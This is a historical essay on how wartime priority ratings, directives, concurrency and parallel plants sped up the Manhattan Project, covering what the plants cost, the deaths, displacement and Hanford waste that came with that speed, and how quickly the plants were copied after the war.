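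In June 1944 Groves had asked for a product of between 0.9 and 3.0 percent uranium-235, and he got the bottom of the range. Feed at 1.4 percent would have doubled the uranium-235 going into Y-12 compared with natural uranium. By the same formula, a doubling throughout would have saved one full doubling time, or seven weeks. But producing that feed would have required a much larger plant and much more steam, at a time when K-25 was about to need the steam itself.

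## How wartime priority shortened the schedule

S-50's first rack started 84 days after Groves approved the plant. In the First World War, American industry typically took 12 to 18 months to go from an artillery order to quantity production, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study of how quickly the United States can arm for a large war. The comparison makes S-50 look faster than it was, because one leaking rack was not quantity production. But much of the time on an ordinary project is spent waiting behind other customers or for land, contracts and workers, and Groves had legal powers to skip a good part of that wait.

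The government had already set up most of the controls Groves used. The War Production Board, created in January 1942, could tell a manufacturer whose orders to fill first. In the First World War, industrial mobilization began only when the United States entered the fighting, and American troops relied mostly on British and French equipment until late 1918, as Cancian and colleagues describe. Groves had a working system from the start, but the factories he needed were already at capacity.

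### What a priority rating did

Manufacturers had to accept orders with a priority rating and schedule them by rank. In July 1942 the Army and Navy Munitions Board gave the project a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, synthetic rubber and high-octane gasoline. According to the Army's history of its priorities program, published by the Department of Energy, an ordinary rating also helped to hide the project's importance.

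In early 1943 the project wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already had AA-1 ratings. Such a line is worse than it looks, because better-rated orders keep arriving while the others wait. If a factory has *B* months of higher-rated work on its books, and new higher-rated orders use up a share *s* of its capacity, then a lower-rated order waits

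wait = *B* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If an order has four months of work ahead of it and *s* is 0.8, it waits 20 months. The four months are only an example, and the 0.8 assumes that General Electric's new orders resembled its old ones. But the formula shows why having $5 million to spend didn't help much.

Within days of taking command, Groves won permission to assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to individual orders that could not otherwise be filled in time. The War Production Board granted it on September 26, 1942. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each use, but the project's work was secret, so its liaison officer in Washington issued the ratings alone and reported each one within 24 hours. According to the Army's historians, nobody else had this authority.

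From October 1942 to March 1946, the project issued AAA ratings for more than $77 million of goods, about 3.5 percent of what it spent during the war. The ratings mattered more than that small share suggests, because a plant cannot start until its last essential part arrives. Between October 1944 and February 1945, the project accounted for $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings issued nationwide, more than the Navy, the merchant shipbuilders and the remaining civilian claimants combined.

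The project's basic rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, but other construction projects moved up at the same time, so its priority rose little relative to theirs.

### Why Groves could not use AAA for everything

Priority ratings did not add factory capacity, so the project's AAA orders delayed other customers' orders. In the summer of 1944 the project needed valves from the Duriron Company in Dayton, Ohio, and reserved about 95 percent of the company's capacity for machining alloy steel. Duriron's other customers included suppliers to the high-octane gasoline program and makers of rayon tire cord and chemicals for heavy ammunition. Officials met repeatedly to settle these conflicts. The Army's account, which is the project's own history, does not record how much the conflicts set back the other programs.

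AAA ratings also lost their effect when too many orders had them. By the spring of 1944, Thordarson Electric in Chicago, which made transformers and other electrical parts, held more than 100 of the project's AAA orders. Contractors and Army officers each told the company that their own job was the most important of the war. The War Production Board division that Thordarson reported to had never heard of the ratings. The liaison office resolved the conflict by scheduling nearly all of the factory's output itself for about a year.

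Constant changes in the order of production also wasted factory time, so in February 1943 the board began to freeze the schedules of certain critical items. The project could not change a frozen schedule with a priority rating. It needed a directive, a written instruction from the board to a particular manufacturer. The project received several thousand directives, more than any other war program, including about 1,200 of the highest grade for steel.

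Directives mattered a great deal to K-25, whose pumps Allis-Chalmers was making in a government-owned factory. In April 1944 the project put AAA ratings on $2.5 million of them, but in July the factory was still behind for lack of machinists. Officials from the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which had their own work at the company, joined a conference in Milwaukee. On August 4 the board ordered Allis-Chalmers to move about 300 machinists from its main plant. The directive also scheduled the remaining 4,880 pumps through March 1945, roughly 600 a month.

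Sometimes the quickest way to get equipment was to find it second-hand. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months. The liaison office learned that the Navy was cancelling contracts at an aircraft factory on Long Island. It stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools, kept Army trucks ready, and got all 70. Over the war the project obtained about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones. Its staff also bought 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by calling warehouses around the country and taking two, three or four pieces at a time.

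Much of this scrambling came from concurrency. Designers still changing their drawings could not predict what they would need in three months, but the board wanted quarterly forecasts of steel, copper and aluminum. The project asked for emergency allotments in the middle of a quarter and returned surpluses at the end. Contractors also learned that the Army would get them whatever they asked for, which gave them less reason to order early. The Army's historians conceded that practically all of these late orders needed AAA ratings, directives or other special help, and that the orders upset production elsewhere.

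### Contracts, land and power

DuPont's preliminary contract was a letter contract, which lets a company start work and get paid before the two sides settle the full terms. Even that contract came nearly three weeks after Groves had told DuPont to begin.

The Army commonly agreed to pay a contractor's costs plus a fixed fee. This saved time because the two sides did not have to agree on a price before the plant was designed. Stone & Webster could not have made a sensible fixed bid on Y-12 from the foundation drawings alone. Because a company on these terms has little reason to economize, the Army checked wages and salaries itself, and Groves and the Under Secretary of War had to approve any salary above $9,000 a year.

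The Army acquired the land by condemnation, which let it take possession before settling the price. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson authorized the purchase of 56,000 acres in Tennessee on September 29, 1942, and on October 6 a federal court gave the Army possession from the following day. Some owners had just two weeks to leave. By the end of May 1943, Stone & Webster had been digging for three months, but the Army had agreed on prices for only about 21,700 of the 53,300 acres it had moved to take. Ordinary purchase would have left the builders negotiating with hundreds of owners.

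Planners expected the Tennessee plants to need 150,000 kilowatts of electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency in the region, said it could supply this if it had priority for the equipment it lacked. At Hanford the worry was a power interruption, because the reactors needed constant cooling water. In September 1944 the War Production Board directed the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal supplier in the Northwest, to serve Hanford ahead of all other customers in an emergency, regardless of its contracts. The emergency never came, so the order did not affect the other customers.

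### Workers

The project also had priority in hiring. The government's employment offices had to send suitable applicants to the project before offering them any other job. According to the Army's history of its personnel program, also published by the Department of Energy, the project was the first organization to use this system. It began informally, to recruit laborers for Tennessee, and later expanded nationwide to recruit for Hanford. In July 1943, a few weeks before digging began for B Reactor, Patterson asked that the project's two main construction jobs take priority over all other activities, and Admiral King, the head of the Navy, agreed.

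The project needed stronger measures to staff the skilled trades. It borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other war plants release theirs, over the employers' protests. Workers who quit while the project still needed them could not get the certificate that other employers required, which in principle kept them out of a new job for 60 days.

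Money was less useful for recruiting workers than for getting equipment. Federal rules limited wages, so contractors could not simply outbid the shipyards and aircraft factories. Officials made some exceptions, such as letting Hanford pay its plant operators about as much as construction workers. The Army also accepted salaries for some scientists that it thought unjustified, because it could not do without those scientists.

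The draft also affected the project's workers. The Army's history divides the deferment rules into five successive periods before the war ended, so the project could not settle the question once. Project officers also helped suppliers, and the one stationed at Duriron handled draft deferments along with materials and schedules.

These powers helped more with recruiting workers than with keeping them, as Y-12's turnover showed. If a site has 10,000 workers and a tenth of them leave each month, it must recruit and train 1,000 people a month to stay the same size. Contractors interviewed departing workers and tried either to persuade them to stay or to transfer them to another part of the project. The Army also worked on the causes of turnover, including poor housing and the shops' opening hours.

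### Secrecy

The Army got the project partly because the program's leaders thought it was the organization best prepared to protect a secret in wartime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Secrecy saved time in some ways. The liaison officer could issue AAA ratings without defending each one in advance, and the project had no public critics to answer. The National Labor Relations Board also held off on most union petitions, because its hearings would have exposed secret information. Employees of a construction contractor at Oak Ridge petitioned as early as the fall of 1943, but the main production plants did not vote until 1946. The delay may have avoided some disputes, to the workers' disadvantage.

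But officials who had never heard of the project could not favor it. On January 31, 1944, Patterson complained to Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline had begun to affect the project's progress. He also assured Nelson that the project's needs had not seriously interfered with other important programs, a claim that would have been hard to make about Duriron six months later.

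In the winter of 1944–45, congestion forced the government to stop nonessential rail freight in the eastern half of the country several times. A blanket exemption would have drawn attention, so the project's offices reported each affected car to Washington, where officers arranged for it to move and recorded no delays. During a shortage of natural gas that winter, the board ranked factories in the order in which it would cut off their supply, and a quick survey found that seven of the project's suppliers might have been ranked incorrectly. The Army had played down their connection to the project, so officials had not known to protect them.

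### How long each plant took

Times in the table are measured from Roosevelt's approval on December 28, 1942, except for S-50, which Groves approved himself. "First operation" means the start of useful work. For Y-12, the table uses the second track because the first broke down during trials.

| Plant | Authorized | Ground broken | First operation | Full operation | Months to first operation | Months to full operation |
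|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 (first tracks) | Dec. 28, 1942 | Feb. 18, 1943 | mid-Jan. 1944 | April 1944 | 13 | 16 |
| K-25 | Dec. 28, 1942 | late May 1943 | early 1945 | Aug. 15, 1945 | about 25 | 32 |
| S-50 | June 24, 1944 | July 9, 1944 | Sept. 16, 1944 | March 1945 | 3 | 9 |
| B Reactor | Dec. 28, 1942 | Aug. 27, 1943 | Sept. 26, 1944 | Feb. 1945 | 21 | 26 |

"Full operation" is the least precisely defined of these dates. For Y-12 it means four Alpha tracks were running together, well below their planned output and with the extension still under construction. S-50 was running all its racks in March 1945 but reached its expected output only in June. Moving any of these dates by a month would not change their order.

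S-50 was by far the fastest to build, but Ferguson copied a Navy design and used steam from another plant. The other three plants are a better guide to how long a new process took under the highest priority available.

### Where the months went

Research, construction and manufacturing overlapped, so the time spent on each adds up to far more than the project's total length. A fairer method is to assign each period to the activity then on the critical path. The estimates here are based on the dates of the main events.

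| Activity on the critical path | K-25 (months) | B Reactor (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 13 | 8 |
| Waiting for components | 14 | less than 1 |
| Physical construction | about 0 | 12 |
| Start-up and repair | 5 | 5 |

For K-25, the research phase ends in January 1944, when Kellex settled on a barrier. Barrier production and the pumps then set the pace until March 1945, when the last scheduled pumps were due. The remaining five months count as start-up.

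Construction is assigned zero months, even though the building was half a mile long, because the builders were usually ahead of the parts they had to install. Crews still had to fit and test each section after its pumps and barriers arrived, so up to about four of the months assigned to components could instead belong to construction. The division between research and components is more certain, because Kellex could not order the final barrier before choosing it.

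Design of B Reactor took the eight months before excavation. Some of that time arguably belongs to construction, because crews had started work on the Hanford site in March 1943, according to the Army's construction history, published by the Department of Energy. Construction lasted until operators began loading fuel in September 1944. The late change to the shield blocks caused a wait of about a week. Xenon caused most of the five months of start-up.

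The two plants therefore needed different kinds of help. At Hanford, construction was on the critical path, and a shortage of pipefitters or electricians could delay the reactor directly, so priority for workers helped more than another AAA rating would have. At K-25, the pumps were late and extra builders would mostly have waited for them, so the 300 machinists working on the pumps in Wisconsin were more useful.

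### Priority, concurrency and parallel paths

Concurrency is the easiest of the three to measure. K-25's power plant and B Reactor would each have started more than seven months later if Kellex had waited for the barrier and DuPont for X-10's first plutonium. K-25's completion might have slipped by less than that, because the real schedule had slack while everyone waited for parts. At B Reactor, construction was on the critical path, so completion would have slipped by nearly the full delay. DuPont might have waited only until X-10 was running, however, which would have meant a delay of only ten weeks.

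Waiting for the test unit would have delayed excavation at Y-12 by six months. The net saving was probably somewhat smaller, because earlier testing might have caught a few of the faults and shortened the two and a half months between the first track's trials and the second track's useful work. Building in parallel therefore saved roughly four to six months.

Running the K-25 and S-50 plants alongside Y-12 saved about two to five months in producing the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, based on an estimate of when Y-12 would have finished alone. Making plutonium as a hedge did not bring that bomb forward.

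The effects of money and priority are much harder to separate, or to measure at all. For about nine weeks in the summer of 1942, the project had an AA-3 rating and no right to use AAA, and it made little progress. Colonel Marshall's delay in buying land also slowed it, so nine weeks is a poor estimate of the time a better rating would have saved. Savings on individual orders are easier to measure, such as the delay of four to six months that Los Alamos avoided on its machine tools. But a saving on one order shortened the whole project only if that order was on the critical path.

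K-25 could not reach full operation until its pumps were delivered. If Allis-Chalmers had made the last 4,880 at half the scheduled rate, they would have taken about eight months longer, and K-25 would have reached full operation in the spring of 1946. Nobody knows how far output would have fallen without the directive and the borrowed machinists, but Allis-Chalmers was short of labor and well behind schedule, and it would not have caught up by itself. Priority probably saved K-25 at least as much time as concurrency did.

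These savings cannot be added together. Starting construction before the design was finished meant that parts were ordered late, and without AAA ratings and directives many of those orders would have waited for months behind other customers. K-25 would then have lost much of the time saved by concurrency. The parallel plants also shared suppliers. Almost every part of the project was buying from Thordarson, so speeding up one plant's transformers could delay another's.

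## What the speed cost, from 1945 to now

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1,889,604,000 on building and running its sites. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, breaks down this total, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reprints the breakdown. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), adds the history's division of each figure into plant and operations. Hewlett and Anderson did not define those terms, but Wellerstein thinks "plant" most plausibly means construction and other one-time purchases.

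| Site or program | Total ($ million) | Plant | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | 512.2 | 458.3 | 53.9 | 27.1% |
| Y-12 | 477.6 | 300.6 | 177.0 | 25.3% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 339.7 | 50.4 | 20.6% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 101.2 | 54.8 | 8.3% |
| Special materials (mostly uranium) | 103.4 | 20.8 | 82.6 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 3.9% |
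| Research and development | 69.7 | 63.3 | 6.4 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 22.6 | 14.7 | 2.0% |
| Clinton Laboratories (X-10) | 26.9 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 1.4% |
| Heavy-water plants | 26.8 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| S-50 | 15.7 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** | **100%** |

The total is lower than the $2.2 billion that the history of Los Alamos gives for the end of the war. The larger figure probably includes spending in 1946.

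The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, though the figure depends on the index used. The GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces, gives about $28 billion in 2025 dollars. Brookings gives $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars without naming its index. Wellerstein used the wages of production workers and got a higher figure, $30 billion in 2012 dollars, because wages have risen faster than prices since the war. Wages are a sensible choice for a project that mostly paid people to build things.

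Popular accounts say that over 80 percent or over 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 83.5 percent. Adding raw materials and the plants that made heavy water as a backup moderator brings the share to 90.4 percent. "Over 80 percent" is the better figure for building and running the production sites, and "over 90 percent" is right only with those additions. The four main plants alone, without X-10 or Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities, accounted for 74 percent.

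Y-12 cost less to build than Hanford but three and a half times as much to run, because it needed so many operators. Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities cost twice as much as Los Alamos.

### What the redundancy cost

The cost of redundancy depends on which plants count as redundant. The narrowest count includes only S-50 and the heavy-water plants, which together cost $42 million, or 2.2 percent of the total. Three of the four heavy-water plants were in the United States and one was in British Columbia. Wellerstein notes that the project never used their output on a large scale during the war.

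The broadest count of what the speed cost relies on hindsight and includes all three uranium plants. They cost $1,005 million, or 53 percent of the total, and supplied the uranium for one of the three bombs exploded in 1945. Hanford and X-10 cost $417 million and supplied the plutonium for the other two. Someone who knew in 1942 that the reactors and the implosion design would both work could have saved about a billion dollars by skipping enrichment. But nobody knew that implosion would work until the test on July 16, 1945, and by then the Army had spent most of the money. If the test had failed, the uranium plants would have been the only source of a bomb.

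The plants can also be compared by the cost of each week they saved. By the earlier estimate, K-25 brought the uranium bomb forward by between five and fifteen weeks, at a cost of $34 million to $102 million a week. S-50 saved about a week for $15.7 million. In an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Abelson remembered the cost as $25 million and recalled congressional testimony that the plant had shortened the war by seven days. Even at that price, S-50 cost less per week saved than any other plant at Oak Ridge, partly because K-25's budget covered its steam supply. The comparison is also unfair to K-25, which went on enriching uranium for decades.

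Groves closed the surplus plants quickly. According to Gosling, he shut S-50 down on September 9, 1945, a week short of a year after its first rack started. That month he also put Y-12's Alpha tracks on standby, because K-25 could now feed the Beta tracks directly. The oldest Alpha tracks had done useful work for about 20 months, and those in the extension for at most 14. At Hanford all three reactors kept running, but the Army closed one of the two plutonium separation areas.

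The accounts do not list the Alpha tracks separately from the rest of Y-12. S-50 and all of Y-12 together had a plant cost of $311 million, so the equipment Groves idled at Oak Ridge had cost less than that, and less than a quarter of what the project spent on plant. S-50 and the Alpha tracks saved time during the war but had almost no value once K-25 was running well.

Brookings divides the project's wartime cost by the four bombs it made, one of them unused, and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. This average is misleading because 73 percent of the money went into plants that could make more bombs. After the war, the government could make another bomb for little more than the cost of running the plants that were still open.

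### The first estimates and the final bill

Cost estimates improved as the work went on, but they were never very accurate. The table compares three early estimates with the same plants' costs through the end of 1945, including operations.

| Date | Estimate | What it covered | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | $50–100 million | Separating enough uranium | $1,005 million | 10 to 20 times |
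| May 1942 | About $100 million per method | Each of five methods | $390–512 million each for the three built at full scale | 4 to 5 times |
| December 1942 | $500 million | K-25, Y-12, Hanford and heavy water | $1,407 million | 2.8 times |

Bush's December estimate is closer to the actual cost if it was meant to cover only construction. The plant cost of those four items was $1,114 million, or 2.2 times his figure. Some of the increase was deliberate, since Groves more than doubled Y-12 in 1943, although he also cut the upper stages of K-25.

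The Army's engineers had distrusted the early cost estimates. In June 1942 the project's budget was about $90 million, including contingencies. Colonel Marshall, Groves's predecessor, later said he had never heard of atomic fission but knew that $90 million would not build much of a plant, "much less four of them". His deputy, Nichols, had recently built a single explosives plant in Pennsylvania for $128 million. The scientists who made the estimates had no comparable construction experience.

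### The project and the war economy

At its peak the project took about 0.4 percent of U.S. GDP, which was roughly $225 billion in 1944. The same share today would be about $120 billion a year. The Pentagon later put the cost of the whole war at $288 billion, so the project accounted for less than 0.7 percent of it.

The B-29, the bomber that carried the atomic bombs, cost more than the project that built them. A rough calculation in the discussion under Wellerstein's article multiplies 3,970 aircraft by about $640,000 each to get $2.5 billion, before any development costs. Brookings estimates that the United States spent $20 billion in 1996 dollars on the atomic bomb through August 1945. That was expensive for a weapon that nobody had yet tested, but it was less than a third of the $64 billion spent on tanks, and less than the $24 billion spent on small arms without their ammunition.

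Records that Reed found show that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated in the country. This is far less than the popular claim of one-seventh.

The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, but Restricted Data (2013), Wellerstein's blog, puts total hires at around 610,000, almost five for every job at the peak. More than 560,000 people had left by December 1946, many because construction was over, but others quit or were fired throughout the war. Because the project had first call on applicants, much of this turnover left fewer workers for other war work.

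The project's dollar cost also understates the strain on other war programs, because it does not count any delays to other customers when the project took most of the capacity of firms such as Duriron.

### People the accounts leave out

The Army paid for the land it took, but the accounts do not include what the residents lost. About 3,000 people had to leave the Oak Ridge site and at least 1,500 the Hanford site. The Wanapum people lost their winter home on the Columbia River, and the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce lost the use of land where they had fished and hunted. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*, work on the Tennessee site was under way before Roosevelt authorized the project on December 28, 1942. Some families therefore gave up their farms before the President had approved the plants.

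The Army also kept housing segregated. At Oak Ridge most Black workers lived in crude plywood huts, and the Army split married couples between separate compounds for men and women. At Hanford Black workers had separate barracks and mess halls. Speed caused the housing shortage, but the Army chose who got the worst housing. The planners had expected a town for 30,000 workers, but about 46,000 people lived there on average in 1944, according to the Army's safety history, published by the Department of Energy.

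The safety history covers January 1943 to June 1945, when employees worked 548 million hours. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* uses it to report 62 deaths at Oak Ridge and Hanford, 54 of them among construction workers, and 3,879 disabling injuries. The Y-12 National Security Complex (2014) counts 17 deaths in the wartime construction of Y-12, out of 24 in the plant's whole history.

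The Army claimed that the project's injury rates were 62 percent below private industry's and estimated that its safety program had saved 94 lives. The Army's other construction work is a fairer comparison. In 1944, contractors on new military construction under the Corps of Engineers had 0.33 deaths per million hours worked, against 0.14 for the project's builders. This is a good record for such hurried work, and the safety program cost only about $2.8 million, or a dollar a month per employee. But the project's construction deaths work out to about 31 a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, roughly three times the American construction industry's rate today.

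The count also has gaps. It excludes Los Alamos, where the Atomic Heritage Foundation lists 24 deaths from 1943 to September 1946, including two scientists killed in radiation accidents and a child who drowned in a pond. The safety history leaves out companies that supplied parts at a fixed price, which would include many of the factories Groves was hurrying. It also leaves radiation and toxic materials to the medical program, and an accident report would not record a cancer that appeared twenty years later.

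That medical program started late. Groves put Stafford Warren in charge of it on November 3, 1943, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one day before X-10 first ran. *AEC health and safety during first 32 years* attributes only six of the 321 accidental deaths in the American atomic program's first 32 years to nuclear causes, but that count leaves out deaths from slow exposure. In 2000 Congress created a program to compensate sick nuclear-weapons workers.

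The hurry at Hanford also affected people living downwind. Fission produces iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and has a half-life of eight days. DuPont had planned to store irradiated fuel for about two months before processing it, which would leave roughly half a percent of the iodine. After one month, about 7 percent is left. Some of the remaining iodine escaped through the stacks when operators dissolved the fuel. Hanford's largest iodine releases came in its first few years, when the demand for plutonium was most urgent and the stacks had no good filters.

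### The waste

At Hanford, operators had to dissolve about a ton of uranium to recover less than a pound of plutonium. Nearly everything else became waste, including almost all the radioactive by-products. Storing the waste as acid would have required stainless steel tanks, and stainless steel was scarce, so engineers neutralized the acid and put the most radioactive waste in tanks of ordinary steel encased in concrete. Each tank had a single steel wall and was not meant to hold the waste permanently. Operators discharged much of the less radioactive liquid into the ground.

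The plants began making waste before anyone had worked out how to treat it. This was concurrency again, but this time the consequences came decades later. Neutralizing the waste increased its volume and made part of it settle as sludge, which is hard to pump out. Many of the old tanks have since leaked.

Today Hanford has about 55 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks, according to the Government Accountability Office. Only a small part of it came from the war. Hanford made about 67 metric tons of plutonium before production ended in the late 1980s. If the three wartime reactors had together made their planned pound a day from February to August 1945, they would have produced about 95 kilograms, or about one part in 700 of that total. Their share of the waste was larger than that, because the first separation process was wasteful and left all the uranium behind.

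The wartime share looks larger when measured by tanks. DuPont built 64 of the 177 during the war, a little over a third, though Cold War operators later refilled many of them. The Atomic Energy Commission also kept building single-walled tanks until the 1960s. The war explains why the first tanks were poor, but the commission had almost twenty years of peacetime budgets to build better ones. Most of the cleanup cost is therefore attributable to the Cold War.

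The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) reports that the Department of Energy raised its estimate of that cost from $107 billion in 2016 to between $323 billion and $677 billion in January 2019. The newest estimate came in April 2025.

| Estimate | Cost to complete | End of cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $323–677 billion | 2095 |
| 2022 | $300–641 billion | 2078 (active work) |
| April 2025 | $364–589 billion | 2086 (active work) |

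The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from the American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion*. They include reactor disposal and long-term care of the site, which the Department of Energy expects to continue until 2100. Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate* reports that active cleanup will take eight years longer than the department estimated in 2022, and that the department had already spent $65 billion. The $72 billion in that headline does not match the published totals, which differ by $64 billion at the low end.

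The high estimate fell by $51 billion, which Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* links to an agreement between the department and Washington State. According to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Washington State Agencies Finalize Agreement on Future Radioactive Tank Waste Cleanup*, the agreement kept the start dates for turning tank waste into glass, 2025 for the less radioactive waste and 2033 for the most radioactive. It also allows the department to set some of the less radioactive waste in grout, a kind of cement, and send it elsewhere. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) estimates that using grout for the rest of that waste could save up to $210 billion. That is more than half of the low estimate, so the choice of treatment affects the final cost far more than the wartime share of the waste does.

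Even the low cleanup estimate is about twelve times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in Wellerstein's 2012 dollars. The comparison is rough because the cleanup figures cover spending to the end of the century and probably include decades of inflation.

Paying for the work on schedule will also be hard. Washington State officials told the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business that Hanford needed $6.15 billion this fiscal year to meet its legal deadlines and would need $6.76 billion in 2027. The department's cleanup office had about $8.5 billion for all 15 of its sites in fiscal 2025, and Hanford's need this year equals nearly three-quarters of that. If Congress does not provide the money, the 2086 date will probably slip again.

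## How fast the plants were copied after the war

Between 1945 and 1956 the United States built more diffusion plants and production reactors, using processes it now knew worked. These plants are a test of replication, or building more copies of a working design. The copies generally cost less relative to their capacity, but most took at least as long to build as the originals.

### K-27

K-27, the extension to the K-25 diffusion plant, came closest to being a pure copy. Crews began building it on April 3, 1945, and finished in December. The Department of Energy dates its operation from January 1946. K-25 took 25 months from approval to first useful output and 32 to full operation.

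K-27 skipped the 13 months that K-25 had spent on research and design. Factories were already making barriers and pumps, the power station was running, and in May 1945 more than 25,000 people were working on the K-25 site. Kellex also planned to use K-27's product from the first day as richer feed for K-25, which it expected to raise the enrichment of K-25's output from 35 to 60 percent uranium-235.

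K-27 was also much smaller, with 540 stages against K-25's 2,892. Only about 60 of K-25's stages were complete at the end of 1944, and crews finished the rest by mid-August 1945, at a rate of nearly 380 a month. K-27's builders averaged 64 a month. They had less reason to hurry after Japan surrendered, but there is no sign that they installed stages faster than K-25's crews had. They saved time because the design was settled and suppliers were already in production.

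Published accounts do not separate K-27's cost. The two plants together had cost $480 million by the end of 1946.

### Bigger diffusion plants

The government then built no more diffusion plants for several years. According to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, the commission inherited little more than the remnants of the Army's organization and facilities in 1947. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, and the start of the Korean War, in June 1950, brought back the urgency. Hewlett and Duncan group the new production plants into four rounds of expansion approved by the end of 1952.

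Oak Ridge gained K-29 and K-31 in 1951 and K-33 in 1954. The commission chose a site at Paducah, Kentucky, in late 1950, and chronologies differ on whether the first unit there began operating in 1952 or 1953. Portsmouth, in southern Ohio, is the best plant to compare with K-25 because it was a complete plant on a new site.

Truman approved the expansion that included Portsmouth in February 1952. The commission picked the site in August, and crews broke ground on November 18, before the architects had finished their drawings. The first cells ran in 1954, and the whole plant was operating early in 1956, about four years after approval. K-25 had taken well over a year less.

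Portsmouth, however, was far more predictable. The planners expected it to take four years and cost $1.2 billion, and the builders finished several months early for about $750 million. (The saving usually quoted, 34 percent, would mean a cost nearer $790 million.) The wartime estimates had been far too low, but the designers of the diffusion plants no longer had to guess whether they could make a barrier.

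Comparing the plants by capacity is harder because Hewlett and Duncan could not publish much of what they saw in the production records, which was still classified. Electricity is a reasonable substitute, since a diffusion plant uses most of its power to pump gas through the barriers. The table compares the 238 megawatts that K-25's own power station could generate with Portsmouth's peak demand of 2,100 megawatts. It also reduces Portsmouth's cost by a third, because prices rose by about half between 1944 and 1954.

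| | K-25 and K-27 | Portsmouth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, wartime dollars | $480 million | $500 million | |
| Construction labor | 110 million hours | 70 million hours | |
| Cost per stage | $140,000 | $123,000 | −12% |
| Cost per square foot of floor | $85 | $50 | −41% |
| Cost per megawatt | $2.0 million | $0.24 million | −88% |
| Labor per stage | 32,000 hours | 17,000 hours | −46% |
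| Labor per square foot | 20 hours | 7 hours | −64% |

Portsmouth looks slightly cheaper or much cheaper, depending on the measure. Most of the difference comes from a design change. Each Portsmouth stage used about seven times as much power as a wartime one, so the plant could do far more separation with only a fifth more stages. The bigger pumps did not cost seven times as much or take seven times as long to install.

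The cost per megawatt also makes Portsmouth look cheaper than it was, because K-25's cost includes its power station, while Portsmouth's leaves out the two large stations that private utilities built in Ohio and Indiana to supply it. Even if those stations had cost as much as the plant itself, including them would leave Portsmouth's cost per megawatt at less than a quarter of the wartime plants'.

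The labor figures are the better evidence of learning because they need no price adjustment. Portsmouth's builders worked under agreements meant to prevent strikes, and they did not have to invent cleaning methods. But the wartime total includes work on K-25's power station, so the comparison overstates how much more efficient the later crews were.

### Copying Hanford

The Army nearly lost the original Hanford reactors to swelling graphite before anyone copied them. In March 1946 it put the B reactor on standby and cut the power of D and F, hoping they would last until replacements were ready. General Electric, which took over Hanford from DuPont after the war, estimated that the reactors had two to five years left.

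In October 1947 the commission tentatively decided on three replacement reactors and two new ones. General Electric's researchers then found that running the graphite hotter let many of the displaced atoms slip back into place, so the old reactors were unlikely to fail suddenly. In December the commission therefore cut the program to one replacement reactor, DR, to be built next to D, and one new reactor, H.

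| Reactor | Approved | Construction began | First operation | Months from approval | Months from start of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Dec. 1942 | Aug. 1943 | Sept. 1944 | 21 | 13 |
| H | Dec. 1947 | April 1948 | Oct. 1949 | 22 | 18 |
| DR | Dec. 1947 | Dec. 1947 | Oct. 1950 | 34 | 34 |
| C | Jan. 1951 | June 1951 | Nov. 1952 | 22 | 17 |
| KW | Feb. 1952 | – | Jan. 1955 | 35 | – |
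| KE | Feb. 1952 | – | April 1955 | 38 | – |

H is the fairest test, because General Electric built it from DuPont's blueprints with a few changes, such as extra control rods and graphite shaped to allow for some swelling. H took a month longer than B from approval to startup, and five months longer from the start of construction to startup. Having the drawings saved about four months before digging began, but slower construction more than offset that. Comparing H's 18 months of construction with B's 21 months from approval to startup makes H look faster only because B's figure includes the time before construction.

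The builders no longer had the advantages that had let them build the B reactor quickly. Harry Winne, a General Electric vice president, told Congress in June 1947 that without a war the commission would have to persuade industry to supply steel and cement. The company that had made the pure graphite had stopped producing it. General Electric annoyed the commission by building houses and waste tanks before it started on reactors. Even Groves advised waiting to build until one of the old reactors failed.

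Carleton Shugg, a shipyard executive, became the commission's manager at Hanford in September 1947. Within seven months, DR's main building was going up, crews were clearing the site for H, and Hanford had more than 10,000 construction workers. Having a manager with authority seems to have helped this project more than the inherited drawings did.

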